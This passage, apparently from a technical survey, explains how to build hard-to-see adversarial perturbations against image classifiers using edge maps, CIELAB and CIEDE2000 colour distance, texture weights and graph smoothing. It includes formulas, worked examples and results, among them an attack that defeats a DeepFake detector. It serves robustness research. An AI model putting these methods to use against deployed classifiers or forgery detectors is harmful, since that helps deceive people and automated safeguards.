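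Bassett and colleagues built their Edge-Aware attack on such a map. They minimise a loss, which is the cross-entropy of the target label in a targeted attack and the negative cross-entropy of the correct label in an untargeted one. Let $\delta_p$ hold the three colour changes at pixel $p$, let $g_p$ hold the matching gradient entries, and let $w_p$ be the edge weight. Treating the loss as a straight-line function, as the sign method does, leaves this problem:

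$$\min_\delta\sum_p g_p\cdot\delta_p\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\delta_p\|_2\le\alpha w_p$$

Each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can solve for each one separately. A product $g_p\cdot\delta_p$ can't be lower than $-\|g_p\|_2\|\delta_p\|_2$, and it reaches that value when the change points directly against the gradient. The best choice uses the whole allowance in that direction:

$$\delta_p=-\alpha\,w_p\,\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|_2}$$

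Pixels where the gradient is zero stay unchanged. Bassett and colleagues print the step with a plus sign, which would raise the loss they want to minimise. A correct implementation either uses a minus sign or keeps the plus sign and maximises the loss of the correct label.

The length of the gradient doesn't affect the size of the step, so a pixel that barely influences the classifier changes as much as an influential one with the same edge weight. Like the sign method, the attack wastes some of its change on pixels that have little effect.

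To strengthen the attack, Bassett and colleagues repeat the step, starting each time from the image produced by the previous one. They don't describe projecting the result back to the original limit, so after several steps a pixel may have changed by more than $\alpha w_p$. A tester who wants to keep each pixel's total change within $\alpha w_p$ has to add that projection.

### Working in CIELAB

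The limit $\alpha w_p$ is only useful if equal distances between colours look equally large. When distance is measured in red, green and blue values, equal distances can look different, as the three crosses on a blue background showed. Bassett and colleagues therefore compute the perturbation in CIELAB, which they call the Color-Aware part of the method. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness $L^*$, from 0 for black to 100 for white, its position $a^*$ between green and red, and its position $b^*$ between blue and yellow.

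The conversion goes through an intermediate space, XYZ. Ordinary image files store brightness on a curved scale, so software first converts the values to amounts of light and then multiplies them by a fixed 3 by 3 matrix to get $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Then

$$L^*=116f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-16,\quad a^*=500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right],\quad b^*=200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right]$$

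where $X_n=95.0489$, $Y_n=100$ and $Z_n=108.8840$ describe white, and

$$f(t)=\begin{cases}\sqrt[3]{t}& t>d^3\\[2pt]\dfrac{t}{3d^2}+\dfrac{4}{29}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad d=\tfrac{6}{29}$$

The cube root approximates how human vision compresses brightness. The straight-line branch replaces it for very dark colours, where the slope of the cube root would grow without limit.

Every step of the conversion has a usable gradient, so the attacker can convert the CIELAB values to RGB before passing them to the classifier, and compute the gradient with respect to the CIELAB values. The attack then tends to alter the colour channels that matter least to the eye. In a photograph of a white dog on green grass, most of the changes to the grass were in the red channel, with some in the blue. The changes were more varied on the dog, where the three channels are about equal.

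Now take $\alpha=10$ and the weights from the Sobel example. Suppose the gradient at a pixel beside the wall is $(0.03,-0.04,0)$ for $L^*$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, which has length 0.05. The pixel may move by $10\times0.5=5$ units, so

$$\delta_p=-5\times(0.6,-0.8,0)=(-3,\,4,\,0)$$

The pixel gets slightly darker and redder, and the loss falls by $5\times0.05=0.25$. A sky pixel with the same gradient can move by at most 0.08 units. Its lightness falls by 0.048, about an eighth of one level at mid-grey, and the loss falls by 0.004. Rounding to whole levels would erase this change.

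### What the restriction costs

On the linear account, if the map allows changes to only a fifth of equally weighted values, the effect falls to a fifth, and each of those values must change five times as much to restore it.

With a graded map, the share of the effect that remains is

$$\frac{\sum_p w_p\|g_p\|_2}{\sum_p\|g_p\|_2}$$

A tester can get this number from a single gradient computation. If it is 0.2, $\alpha$ must be five times as large as it would be without the map. The increase is smaller if the classifier is most sensitive near edges.

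### Tests on photographs and faces

Bassett and colleagues attacked Inception v3 using 100 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. They compared their attacks with the repeated sign method and with L-BFGS, an older attack that penalises the L2 size of the change. Untargeted attacks ran for five steps, and targeted attacks, which aimed for the label "coffee mug", ran for ten. The times in the table are averages for ten steps on a graphics card.

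| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 92% | 100% | 0.52 |
| Repeated sign method | 100% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Color-Aware | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |
| Color-and-Edge-Aware | 91% | 91% | 0.36 |

The edge map therefore lowered the success rate by nine percentage points and added almost no time. Only 3% of the photographs resisted both the untargeted and the targeted version, so when one version failed, the other usually worked. For each attack, the researchers had chosen the strength $\alpha$ that worked on the most photographs out of the first ten, so the success rates don't compare the attacks at equal visibility.

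On one photograph of a submarine, the edge-weighted perturbation had nearly the same L2 size as the sign method's (3.77 against 3.82), but its changes added up to 987, against 1,558. It made fewer or smaller changes in most places and larger ones in a few, mainly in the water. Bassett and colleagues saw traces in the sky or around the submarine's equipment with every other attack, even L-BFGS, whose perturbation was the smallest, with an L2 size of 1.89 and a sum of 538.

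They tested visibility on all 100 photographs with NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality. The predicted rating changed least for the Color-and-Edge-Aware images. No people took part, and a rating can stay the same even when a viewer would notice a difference, so the result only weakly supports the claim that the changes are hard to see.

The other experiment used 5,405 faces from videos, some authentic and some DeepFakes. A detector based on ResNet-50 had an average precision of 0.982 on them, where 1 means it ranks every fake above every authentic face. After 15 steps at $\alpha=10$, the average precision fell to 0.37, which Bassett and colleagues describe as worse than guessing. In the example they show, the inner part of the face is largely unchanged. They altered the authentic faces as well as the fakes. A forger can't normally alter other people's authentic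 pictures, so the drop would probably be smaller in practice.

### Perceptual colour distance

An edge map doesn't help in smooth areas, such as a blue sky or a plain red car, but colour can. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) illustrates this with a solid green patch. Random noise of up to 15 levels is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue channel.

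They measure colour change with CIEDE2000, a formula that corrects known faults in plain CIELAB distance:

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\tfrac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\tfrac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

The three differences are in lightness, colourfulness and hue. The factors $S_L$, $S_C$, $S_H$ and $R_T$ come from large studies with human viewers and depend on the colours being compared. Bassett and colleagues preferred plain CIELAB because their one-step solution needs a simple distance in a colour space, and CIEDE2000 isn't one in any colour space.

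Zhao and colleagues instead use an iterative attack called PerC-AL. If the classifier still labels the current image correctly, the attack takes a step that makes an error more likely. If the image already fools the classifier, the attack takes a step that reduces the total colour distance, the root of the summed squares of $\Delta E$ over all pixels. Alternating between these steps replaces the long search for the constant $c$ in the Carlini–Wagner attack. PerC-AL rounds the image to whole levels after each step and returns the successful image with the smallest colour distance.

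Every attack succeeded on all 1,000 photographs in a targeted test with Inception v3. Dividing the total colour distance in the table by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical distance per pixel.

| Attack | L2 size | Largest change, in levels | Total colour distance | Typical distance per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign method | 2.51 | 1.6 | 318 | 1.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 | 0.38 |
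| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL halved the colour distance of the Carlini–Wagner attack but doubled the largest change to any pixel value (the L-infinity norm). The sign method had by far the smallest L-infinity norm but the greatest colour distance, so a tester who looked only at the L-infinity norm would wrongly rank it best and PerC-AL worst.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rough guide to the scale. People can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. By that guide, the change to a typical pixel is invisible with both PerC-AL and Carlini–Wagner, so PerC-AL's advantage matters little. It matters more when the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong. When a wrong class's logit had to exceed the correct one's by 40, the average distance was 0.39 for PerC-AL,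 0.81 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.93 for the sign method, though individual pixels can lie well above 1. The guide also applies to pairs of colours, and noise on a smooth surface may be easier or harder to see than a single changed colour.

A perturbation can have a low colour distance and still change more than the fine detail. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, PerC-AL had a colour distance of 91, against 124 for their own attack, which penalises low-frequency changes. But PerC-AL's low-frequency change was 1.59, against 0.06 for their attack and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner.

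Zhao and colleagues also combined the two ideas. They computed the standard deviation of each 3 by 3 block, scaled it to a texture weight $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and multiplied the colour distance at each pixel by $1-\sigma$, which penalizes changes less in textured regions. In their example, the perturbation moves from smooth areas to textured ones. They leave a fuller test to future work and acknowledge that colour distance doesn't help much in smooth regions with little colour, such as an overcast sky or a white wall.

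### Weighting by local variation

A strong edge is a poor hiding place if it is clean and straight. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, therefore require variation in both directions. For each colour value they take the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and that of the pixel and its upper and lower neighbours. The weight is the square root of the smaller one:

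$$\sigma=\sqrt{\min(\sigma_{\text{horizontal}},\,\sigma_{\text{vertical}})}$$

At the wall in the Sobel example, the horizontal deviation is 57 levels, but the vertical deviation is zero because each column is uniform. The weight is therefore zero, whereas the Sobel weight was 0.5. In foliage, both deviations might be 20 levels, or 0.078 of the full range, which gives a weight of 0.28.

Croce and Hein let each value change by at most a fraction $\kappa\sigma$ of itself. With $\kappa=0.4$, their setting for CIFAR-10, a foliage value of 130 could change by about 15 levels. The red, green and blue values of a pixel rise or fall together, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps roughly the same colour. Their attacks also limit how many pixels may change. By changing at most 100 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, the white-box version cut a standard network's accuracy from 88% to 28%. They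 put the success rate of such attacks at 50% to 70%, lower than for the usual attacks.

*IAP* uses the same weight to hide an entire patch. It defines visual sensitivity as $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$, where the small constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the sensitivity is 100 at a perfectly flat pixel and about 3.4 at the foliage pixel.

The attack first chooses where to put the patch. A method called Grad-CAM estimates how much each part of the picture contributes to the correct answer. The attack divides this estimate by the visual sensitivity at each pixel, adds up the results for every possible position, and picks the highest total. It then adjusts the pixels in the patch to make the target label more likely and the correct one less likely, with a penalty on

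$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_p\frac{|x'_p-x_p|}{\sigma_p+\lambda}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels in the patch. With $\lambda=0.01$, one level of change costs 29 times as much at the flat pixel as at the foliage pixel. The update rule also takes larger steps where sensitivity is low. There is no fixed limit on the change, so the penalty alone has to keep it small.

On ImageNet photographs, the patch covered 14% of the picture and the target label was "toaster". The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time against ResNet-50, compared with 97.8% for projected gradient descent confined to a patch of the same size with a budget of 16/255. On a large vision transformer, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and projected gradient descent 70.5%. SSIM compares two images by mean, contrast and correlation, and equals 1 when they are identical. Inside the patch, it was 0.94 for the attack and 0.79 for projected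 gradient descent.

*IAP* also reports a test in which 28 people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of an original and an altered picture. They picked out the altered picture in 4.2% of the *IAP* pairs and 94.5% of the gradient-descent pairs. The difference is too large to dismiss, but the 4.2% may be too low, because participants with only a slight suspicion could answer that both pictures looked clean. The gradient-descent attack also had no perceptual weighting, so it's unclear from this test how much of the improvement comes from the sensitivity map and how much from choosing a better position or stopping sooner.

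### Penalising distance from edges

In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (July 2026) direct changes towards edges for the opposite reason: people notice changes there. They look for a small change that corrects a misclassified picture, so that a person can see what caused the error.

They use a neural network, Holistically-Nested Edge Detection, to estimate the probability $M_i$ that pixel $i$ lies on an edge. With $d_i$ as the distance to the nearest edge, the weight of a pixel is

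$$W_i=\eta+(1-\eta)\big[1-(1-q+qM_i)\,a_i\big],\qquad a_i=a_0+(1-a_0)\,e^{-d_i^2/(2\tau^2)}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how quickly the preference fades with distance, $a_0$ is the preference that remains far from any edge, $q$ sets the influence of the detector's probability, and $\eta$ keeps the weight above zero. With $a_0=0.1$, $\tau=3$, $q=0.5$ and $\eta=0.01$, a pixel on an edge with $M_i=0.9$ has a weight of 0.06. A pixel ten pixels from the edge with $M_i=0$ has a weight of 0.95, so changing it is penalized 16 times as heavily.

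The penalty multiplies each weight by a function of the change that rises quickly and then levels off:

$$\sum_i W_i\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-10|x'_i-x_i|}}-1\right)$$

Changing a pixel by 0.3 of the full range adds a penalty of 0.91 times the weight, and changing it by 0.6 adds 0.995 times the weight. The total penalty is therefore roughly a count of the changed pixels, and once a pixel has changed a lot, changing it further adds almost nothing. A separate penalty on the squared change limits the total size of the change.

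Kuriabov and colleagues then undo every change below a threshold. They try thresholds from 1 to 10 levels and keep the highest one at which the picture still gets the desired label. They justify this by saying that people usually can't see changes of less than 10 levels. An attacker who copied this step would delete the least visible changes and keep the most visible ones.

On 50 misclassified photographs of flowers, the method changed fewer pixels than two earlier explanation methods and kept the changes closer to edges. The method penalises distance to edges, so the closeness to edges shows that the penalty works as designed, but does not show whether perturbations near edges are hard to see.

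### Where edge maps fail

In a picture with few edges, the attack can change only a few pixels by much. In a photograph of an aeroplane against a clear sky, for example, nearly all the weight is on the plane's outline. The attacker can raise $\alpha$, but this concentrates a strong perturbation in a thin line. Bassett and colleagues conclude from their failed attacks that success depends on the region and the target label. They don't report whether the photographs on which the attack failed had fewer edges than the others.

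Scaling the map causes trouble in low-contrast pictures. If the strongest edge in a foggy scene is a step of 25 levels, its Sobel strength is 100. Dividing by the greatest strength in that picture gives this faint edge a weight of 1, twice the weight of the 120-level step at the wall. Dividing by the same number for every picture avoids this, but then the attack can hardly change the foggy picture and is more likely to fail.

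Some attackers turn the map into a mask that allows full changes above a threshold and none below it. The perturbation then stops abruptly, and a band of grain beside a smooth sky can be visible even if each change is small. A graded Sobel map can also stop abruptly, as it does across the wall, where the weights are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Averaging each weight with its two neighbours softens them to 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.17, but it also allows some grain on a sky pixel that previously had a weight of 0.

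Object outlines are the hardest case because they produce the highest Sobel values. The clean edge of a wall gets a larger allowance than the leaves next to it, although the leaves hide changes better. Croce and Hein's rule removes the allowance only where an outline runs exactly horizontally or vertically. A clean diagonal roofline keeps its allowance because the pixel values there vary in both directions. A map that separates texture from outlines would have to be computed from a larger area than each pixel's immediate neighbours.

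All these maps also control only the size of each pixel's change, so neighbouring pixels can still change in opposite directions. *IAP* lists this as a limitation because it can leave a single pixel unnaturally bright or dark beside its neighbours. Preventing this requires a rule that links the changes at neighbouring pixels, which graph smoothing provides.

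## Making the change smooth wherever the image is smooth

Zhang and colleagues make the change at each pixel depend on the changes around it, to keep neighbouring pixels from changing in opposite directions. If neighbouring pixels look alike in the original image, they change by similar amounts, while pixels on opposite sides of an edge can change differently. For example, a whole sky can become slightly lighter without looking grainy.

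### Pixels as a graph

The method treats the picture as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each pixel is a point, and the link between pixels $i$ and $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij}=k_f(x_i,x_j)\,k_s(p_i,p_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ and $p_i$ is its position. The function $k_f$ falls as the colours differ more, and $k_s$ falls as the pixels get farther apart. Usually $k_s$ is zero except between nearest neighbours, so most pairs of pixels are not linked.

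In the experiments, $k_f$ falls exponentially with the colour difference. Suppose it falls by a factor of $e$ for every 10 levels. Neighbours of the same colour then have a link weight of 1, neighbours 2 levels apart have 0.82, and neighbours 46 levels apart have 0.01. The weights depend only on the original picture, so the attacker computes them once.

### The smoothing objective

Let $z$ be a raw perturbation and $r$ its smoothed version. The smoothing picks the $r$ that minimises

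$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\left\|\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{r_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|r-z\|^2$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of all link weights at pixel $i$. The first term penalises differences between linked pixels, and a stronger link makes the penalty larger. The second term keeps $r$ close to $z$. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha=0$ the perturbation stays as it was, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the smoothing becomes very strong.

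The objective is quadratic in $r$, so setting its derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations with exactly one solution:

$$(I-\alpha\mathcal{W})\,r=(1-\alpha)\,z,\qquad \mathcal{W}_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

This solution, $s(z)$, gives each pixel a weighted sum of the raw changes. The weights in that sum don't add up to 1, so a uniform brightening would come out uneven. Zhang and colleagues correct this by row normalisation. They smooth a perturbation that equals 1 everywhere, written $\mathbf{1}$, and divide by the result at each pixel:

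$$\hat s(z)_i=\frac{s(z)_i}{s(\mathbf{1})_i}$$

Each pixel's new change is now a weighted average of the raw changes.

### A chain of three pixels

Take three greyscale pixels in a row. The first two look alike and have a link of weight 1. An edge separates the second from the third, and their link has weight 0.01. The sums of the link weights are 1, 1.01 and 0.01, which gives $\mathcal{W}_{12}=0.995$ and $\mathcal{W}_{23}=0.0995$. With $\alpha=0.9$ and a raw change of $(1,-1,1)$, the equations are

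$$\begin{aligned}r_1-0.896\,r_2&=0.1\\-0.896\,r_1+r_2-0.090\,r_3&=-0.1\\-0.090\,r_2+r_3&=0.1\end{aligned}$$

Their solution is about $(0.093,-0.008,0.099)$. Smoothing $(1,1,1)$ in the same way gives $(1.036,1.045,0.194)$, and dividing the first result by the second gives

$$(0.09,\,-0.01,\,0.51)$$

The opposite changes at the two similar pixels almost cancel, while the pixel across the edge keeps about half of its change. The table shows how much each raw change contributes to each average.

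| New change at | From pixel 1 | From pixel 2 | From pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Pixel 2 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Pixel 3 | 22% | 24% | 54% |

Pixel 3 gets 46% of its average from across the edge, even though that link has a weight of only 0.01. This happens because pixel 3 has no other link, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ makes a link's influence depend on its weight relative to the pixel's other links. If a fourth pixel of the same colour follows the third, with a link of weight 1, the share falls to 4%.

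For ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.997, which smooths over much longer distances. In a flat area, the average at a pixel equals the average over the endpoints of random walks that start there and stop with probability $1-\alpha$ before each step. These walks typically end about 3 pixels away at $\alpha=0.9$ and about 18 pixels away at $\alpha=0.997$. With the larger value, 38% of the average at the third pixel in the chain of four comes from across the edge, because its own side has only two pixels. The changes in large regions stay much more separate, but the change in a small isolated detail mostly follows that of its surroundings.

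The division also affects texture. Multiplying every link weight by the same number leaves $\mathcal{W}$ unchanged, so a pattern in which all neighbours differ equally would be smoothed as much as a clear sky. Real foliage is less regular, so the perturbation at each leaf pixel mainly follows that of the most similar neighbours and can vary more than it does in the sky.

### Searching through the smoothing

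Adding the pairwise penalty, $\mu\sum w_{ij}\|r_i/\sqrt{d_i}-r_j/\sqrt{d_j}\|^2$, to the Carlini–Wagner objective would be simpler, but it would smooth large regions slowly. The penalty's gradient at a pixel involves only the pixels linked to it, so each step of the search passes information only to neighbouring pixels. Evening out a change across 100 pixels of sky takes at least 100 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. A larger $\mu$ penalises differences between neighbours more strongly but doesn't make the information travel further per step.

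Zhang and colleagues therefore smooth the whole perturbation at every step. The attack searches over the raw perturbation $z$, which they call a latent variable, and adds only its smoothed version to the picture:

$$\min_z\ \lambda\,\|\hat s(z)\|^2+\ell\big(x+\hat s(z)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the size of the change. The search starts at $z=0$. At each step, the attack smooths $z$, adds the result to the image, clips the values to the valid range and runs the classifier. It then computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and carries it back through the smoothing to update $z$. Because the smoothing is linear, carrying the gradient back smooths it too.

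Carlini and Wagner used tanh instead of clipping because a clipped pixel has a zero gradient and can get stuck outside the valid range. In this method, the size penalty and the neighbouring pixels can bring such a pixel back into range.

The smoothing doesn't strictly rule out any perturbation, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a constraint. The linear equations also work in reverse, so every grainy perturbation is the smoothed version of some $z$. In the chain of three, smoothing $z=(19.7,-19.9,2.9)$ gives exactly $(1,-1,1)$. The attack penalises the size of $\hat s(z)$ but not of $z$, so the perturbation stays smooth only because the search starts at zero and takes a limited number of steps. With many more steps, or larger ones, the result may not be smooth, so it is worth checking.

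### Conjugate gradients

A picture of 299 by 299 pixels gives 89,401 equations for each colour channel, so the inverse of the matrix $I-\alpha\mathcal{W}$ would have almost 8 billion entries. Zhang and colleagues compute the inverse in advance for small pictures of digits, but use the conjugate gradient method for photographs.

This method starts from a guess for $r$, multiplies it by the matrix and compares the result with the right-hand side. It then corrects the guess repeatedly, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier corrections. The matrix has to be symmetric and positive-definite, which this one is for any $\alpha$ below 1. If each pixel is linked to four neighbours, a row has only five non-zero entries, so multiplying by the matrix once takes about 447,000 scalar multiplications instead of 8 billion.

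Each round still carries information only one pixel further, but it doesn't require running the classifier. Fifty rounds took 0.33 seconds on average, and carrying the gradient back through them took another 0.43. In total, the smooth attack took 205 seconds per photograph, compared with 47 for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, although Zhang and colleagues hadn't tried to optimize their code for speed.

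### White-box results

Zhang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted only the ones the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rate and the average L2 size of the successful perturbations for two convolutional networks.

| Attack | Inception v3: success | L2 size | ResNet v2-50: success | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
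| Repeated sign method | 100% | 5.54 | 99% | 7.58 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 4.91 | 99% | 9.84 |
| Carlini–Wagner with smoothing | 99% | 3.00 | 98% | 5.99 |
| L2 projected gradient descent | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 3.63 |
| The same with smoothed gradients | 96% | 2.10 | 93% | 4.80 |

Smoothing cut the average size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation by 39% on both networks and hardly affected the attack's success. On Inception v3, the typical change per value fell from 2.4 levels to 1.5. But projected gradient descent with a limit on the L2 norm and no smoothing needed a typical change of only 0.9 levels.

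The 2020 journal version has the same success rates and L2 sizes as the 2019 preprint. It adds running times and most apparent distortion, a computed score of how visible a change is. In an earlier comparison of fifteen such scores, this one matched people's judgements most closely. The smooth attack scored better than the Carlini–Wagner attack on 93% of the photographs. On most of the others, both scores were so low that the changes were almost equally hard to see. The smooth perturbations were also smaller on average, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from their smoothness.

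### Does smoothing cost nothing?

The journal version also makes the stronger claim that smoothness comes "for free" in white-box attacks, apart from the extra computing time. Zhang and colleagues call this surprising, since a restriction should make an attack harder. They suggest that smoothing guided by the picture hinders the attack less than smoothing that ignores it.

A simpler explanation for the fall in L2 change from 4.91 to 3.00 is that the ordinary Carlini–Wagner search missed much smaller changes that would have worked. Every smooth perturbation is also available to that search, so a perfect search without smoothing would never need a larger change than one with it.

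Other tests confirm that the baseline was weak. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on Inception v3 with nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps and got an average L2 size of 0.47. With only four rounds of 25 steps, the average was 1.58, still about half that of the smooth attack.

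*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), published later that year by the team behind the smooth attack, reported similar results. It also used Inception v3 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but with a learning rate ten times lower and a smaller starting weight on misclassification. With these settings, the Carlini–Wagner attack reached 1.70 in five rounds of 20 steps. The paper's new attack, which moves along the boundary between classes while shrinking the perturbation, reached 0.28.

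It is less clear why smoothing helped the poorly tuned attack. The attack's optimiser, Adam, at first changes every value by about the same amount, however small the gradient. Averaging these changes over similar neighbours cancels many of them, which may have kept the perturbation from growing too large. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the way Adam handles L2 penalties explains part of the gap between Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent.

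The results show that an attack can succeed almost every time with a smooth perturbation of moderate size. Neither paper tunes the attack equally well with and without smoothing, so the results don't show how much harder smoothing makes the attack.

Rounding also affects such a test. *Walking on the Edge* measures distortion on images with whole-number pixel values. Its attack's distortion was 0.28 when it allowed for rounding at every step, but 1.43 when it rounded only at the end. Late rounding may affect smooth perturbations more than grainy ones. Rounding completely removes a change of 0.4 levels across a whole sky, whereas grain of the same L2 size has some values above half a level, which survive.

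### Smoothing only the gradient

Zhang and colleagues also tried a quicker method, which smooths the gradient at each step of projected gradient descent and then rescales it to the usual length. As the table shows, this made the attack worse on both networks. On handwritten digits, the average L2 size nearly doubled, from 1.71 to 3.36.

The smoothed gradient can point in a very different direction from the original. In the chain of three, if the gradient is $(1,-1,1)$, its smoothed version is $(0.09,-0.01,0.51)$. The cosine between the two is 0.68, so a step of the same length changes the loss by only 68% as much. In a large flat area, a gradient with many alternating signs cancels almost entirely, and the rescaling scales what little remains up to full length. The attack then has to make a larger change to succeed. The effect is strongest for images of digits, which have large areas of plain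 black and white.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothing has to be part of the objective. Their examples support this, since the quick method visibly changed some photographs, but their ImageNet averages don't. On Inception v3, the quick method's perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.10, against 3.00 for the full smooth attack. The quick method's lower success rate can't easily explain the difference, because the extra 3% of photographs would have needed an average L2 size of about 32 to raise its average to 3.00. The quick method did have the advantage that the researchers tried several budgets and kept the smallest successful change for each photograph.

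### Photographs with flat stripes

The smooth attack needs some of its largest changes on pictures of wide, flat stripes. All the pixels in a stripe are strongly linked, so they have to change by almost the same amount, which leaves few ways to alter the picture.

In the extreme case, the image is divided into ten equal stripes and each stripe must change uniformly in each colour channel, so the attacker can choose only 30 numbers instead of 268,203. If the signs of the gradient are random within a stripe of about 8,900 pixels, averaging leaves roughly 1/95 of the gradient's length, and the attack would need a change about 95 times as large. Real gradients are less random and the smoothing is less strict, but the calculation shows why the perturbation grows. The attack can still succeed, but the change may no longer be small.

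### Smoothness that ignores the picture

Other attacks make the perturbation smooth everywhere, whatever the picture shows. A common way is to add a total variation loss, which sums the differences between neighbouring values. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic signs with printed patches, uses absolute differences:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big(|p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}|+|p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}|\big)$$

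where $M$ is the set of pixels in the patch and $p$ holds their values. The loss suppresses fine noise and checkerboard patterns. *CDUPatch* (2025) instead takes the square root of the two squared differences at each pixel. A pixel that differs by 3 levels from one neighbour and by 4 from the other adds 7 to the absolute version, before the division by $|M|$, and 5 to the square-root version.

Total variation allows sharp edges. With absolute differences, one jump of 10 levels adds as much to the loss as ten steps of 1 level. With squared differences, as in the graph objective, the jump would add ten times as much as the steps. But the loss doesn't depend on where the edges of the original picture are, so it penalizes a jump in the middle of a clear sky no more than one at a roofline. Both papers apply the loss to the patch alone. *The Outline of Deception* relies on separate texture constraints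 to make the patch less conspicuous.

Heng, Zhou and Jiang (2018), in *Harmonic Adversarial Attack Method*, build the perturbation from a formula with a few adjustable parameters. They use harmonic functions, which satisfy Laplace's equation:

$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial u^2}+\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial v^2}=0$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical positions. For $h=u^2-v^2$, the two terms are 2 and −2. An edge detector based on this sum finds no edges in the perturbation. The attack adjusts the parameters by gradient descent and can also rotate, shift and stretch the pattern. Stretching it by different amounts in the two directions breaks the equation, since $u^2-4v^2$ gives −6, although the pattern remains smooth.

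The results can look like shadows, uneven exposure or a colour adjustment. Fourteen people compared 100 pairs of images in which the two changes had a similar relative size. They preferred the greyscale harmonic version to the sign method in 96% of pairs, but to Carlini–Wagner in only 50%. They preferred the colour version to Carlini–Wagner in 29%. Heng and colleagues found that strong harmonic changes look unnatural over sky and sea, where even a smooth pattern stands out.

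Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *SmoothFool*, start from DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary between classes as flat near the picture and moves straight towards it. If $w$ is the direction at right angles to that boundary and $x_p$ is the point DeepFool reaches, SmoothFool blurs $w$ into $\tilde w$ and moves along the blurred direction until it meets the same flat boundary:

$$r=\frac{w^\top(x_p-x)}{w^\top\tilde w}\,\tilde w$$

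The change has to be $1/\cos\theta$ times as large as the direct change, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\tilde w$, so it is twice as large at 60 degrees. Since the real boundary isn't flat, the attack repeats the step until the label changes.

Ordinary clipping would make the perturbation less smooth, because it changes the pixels that are out of range but not their neighbours. SmoothFool instead blurs a map of the out-of-range pixels and uses it to reduce the perturbation both at those pixels and around them. The attack by Zhang and colleagues clips each pixel separately, so its changes can become uneven where the original image is almost black or white.

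With a Gaussian blur of 2 pixels, SmoothFool succeeded on more than 99.9% of images. On ImageNet with the VGG16 network, fine detail made up 5% of the perturbation's squared size, compared with 87% for DeepFool. Dabouei and colleagues report that perturbation size increased 1.8 times, but their averages give about 2 times on ImageNet and 8 times on CIFAR-10. The same blur covers a much larger part of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide.

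Dabouei and colleagues also tested a roughness penalty in place of blurring. This attack succeeded on only 58% to 63% of ImageNet pictures, even though its perturbations had an average L2 size of about 4.9, compared with less than 0.6 for SmoothFool. The result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' argument against a simple penalty, though Dabouei and colleagues had set the penalty's weight to make the perturbations as smooth as possible.

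Very smooth changes can still fool a classifier. On ImageNet, SmoothFool succeeded on every picture when the perturbation had a blur of up to 19 pixels, and on 20% with a blur of 165. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on half the pictures with a blur of 33 pixels, which reduces the perturbation to little more than a constant shift in each colour channel. Such a shift leaves the edges in place but may visibly tint the picture.

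Attackers also choose smooth perturbations for reasons other than appearance. In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhou and Hou use smoothing to help an image fool other classifiers. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) searches only low-frequency changes, so that an attacker without access to gradients needs fewer tries. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) attributes the benefit to the low frequencies themselves rather than to the smaller number of possible changes.

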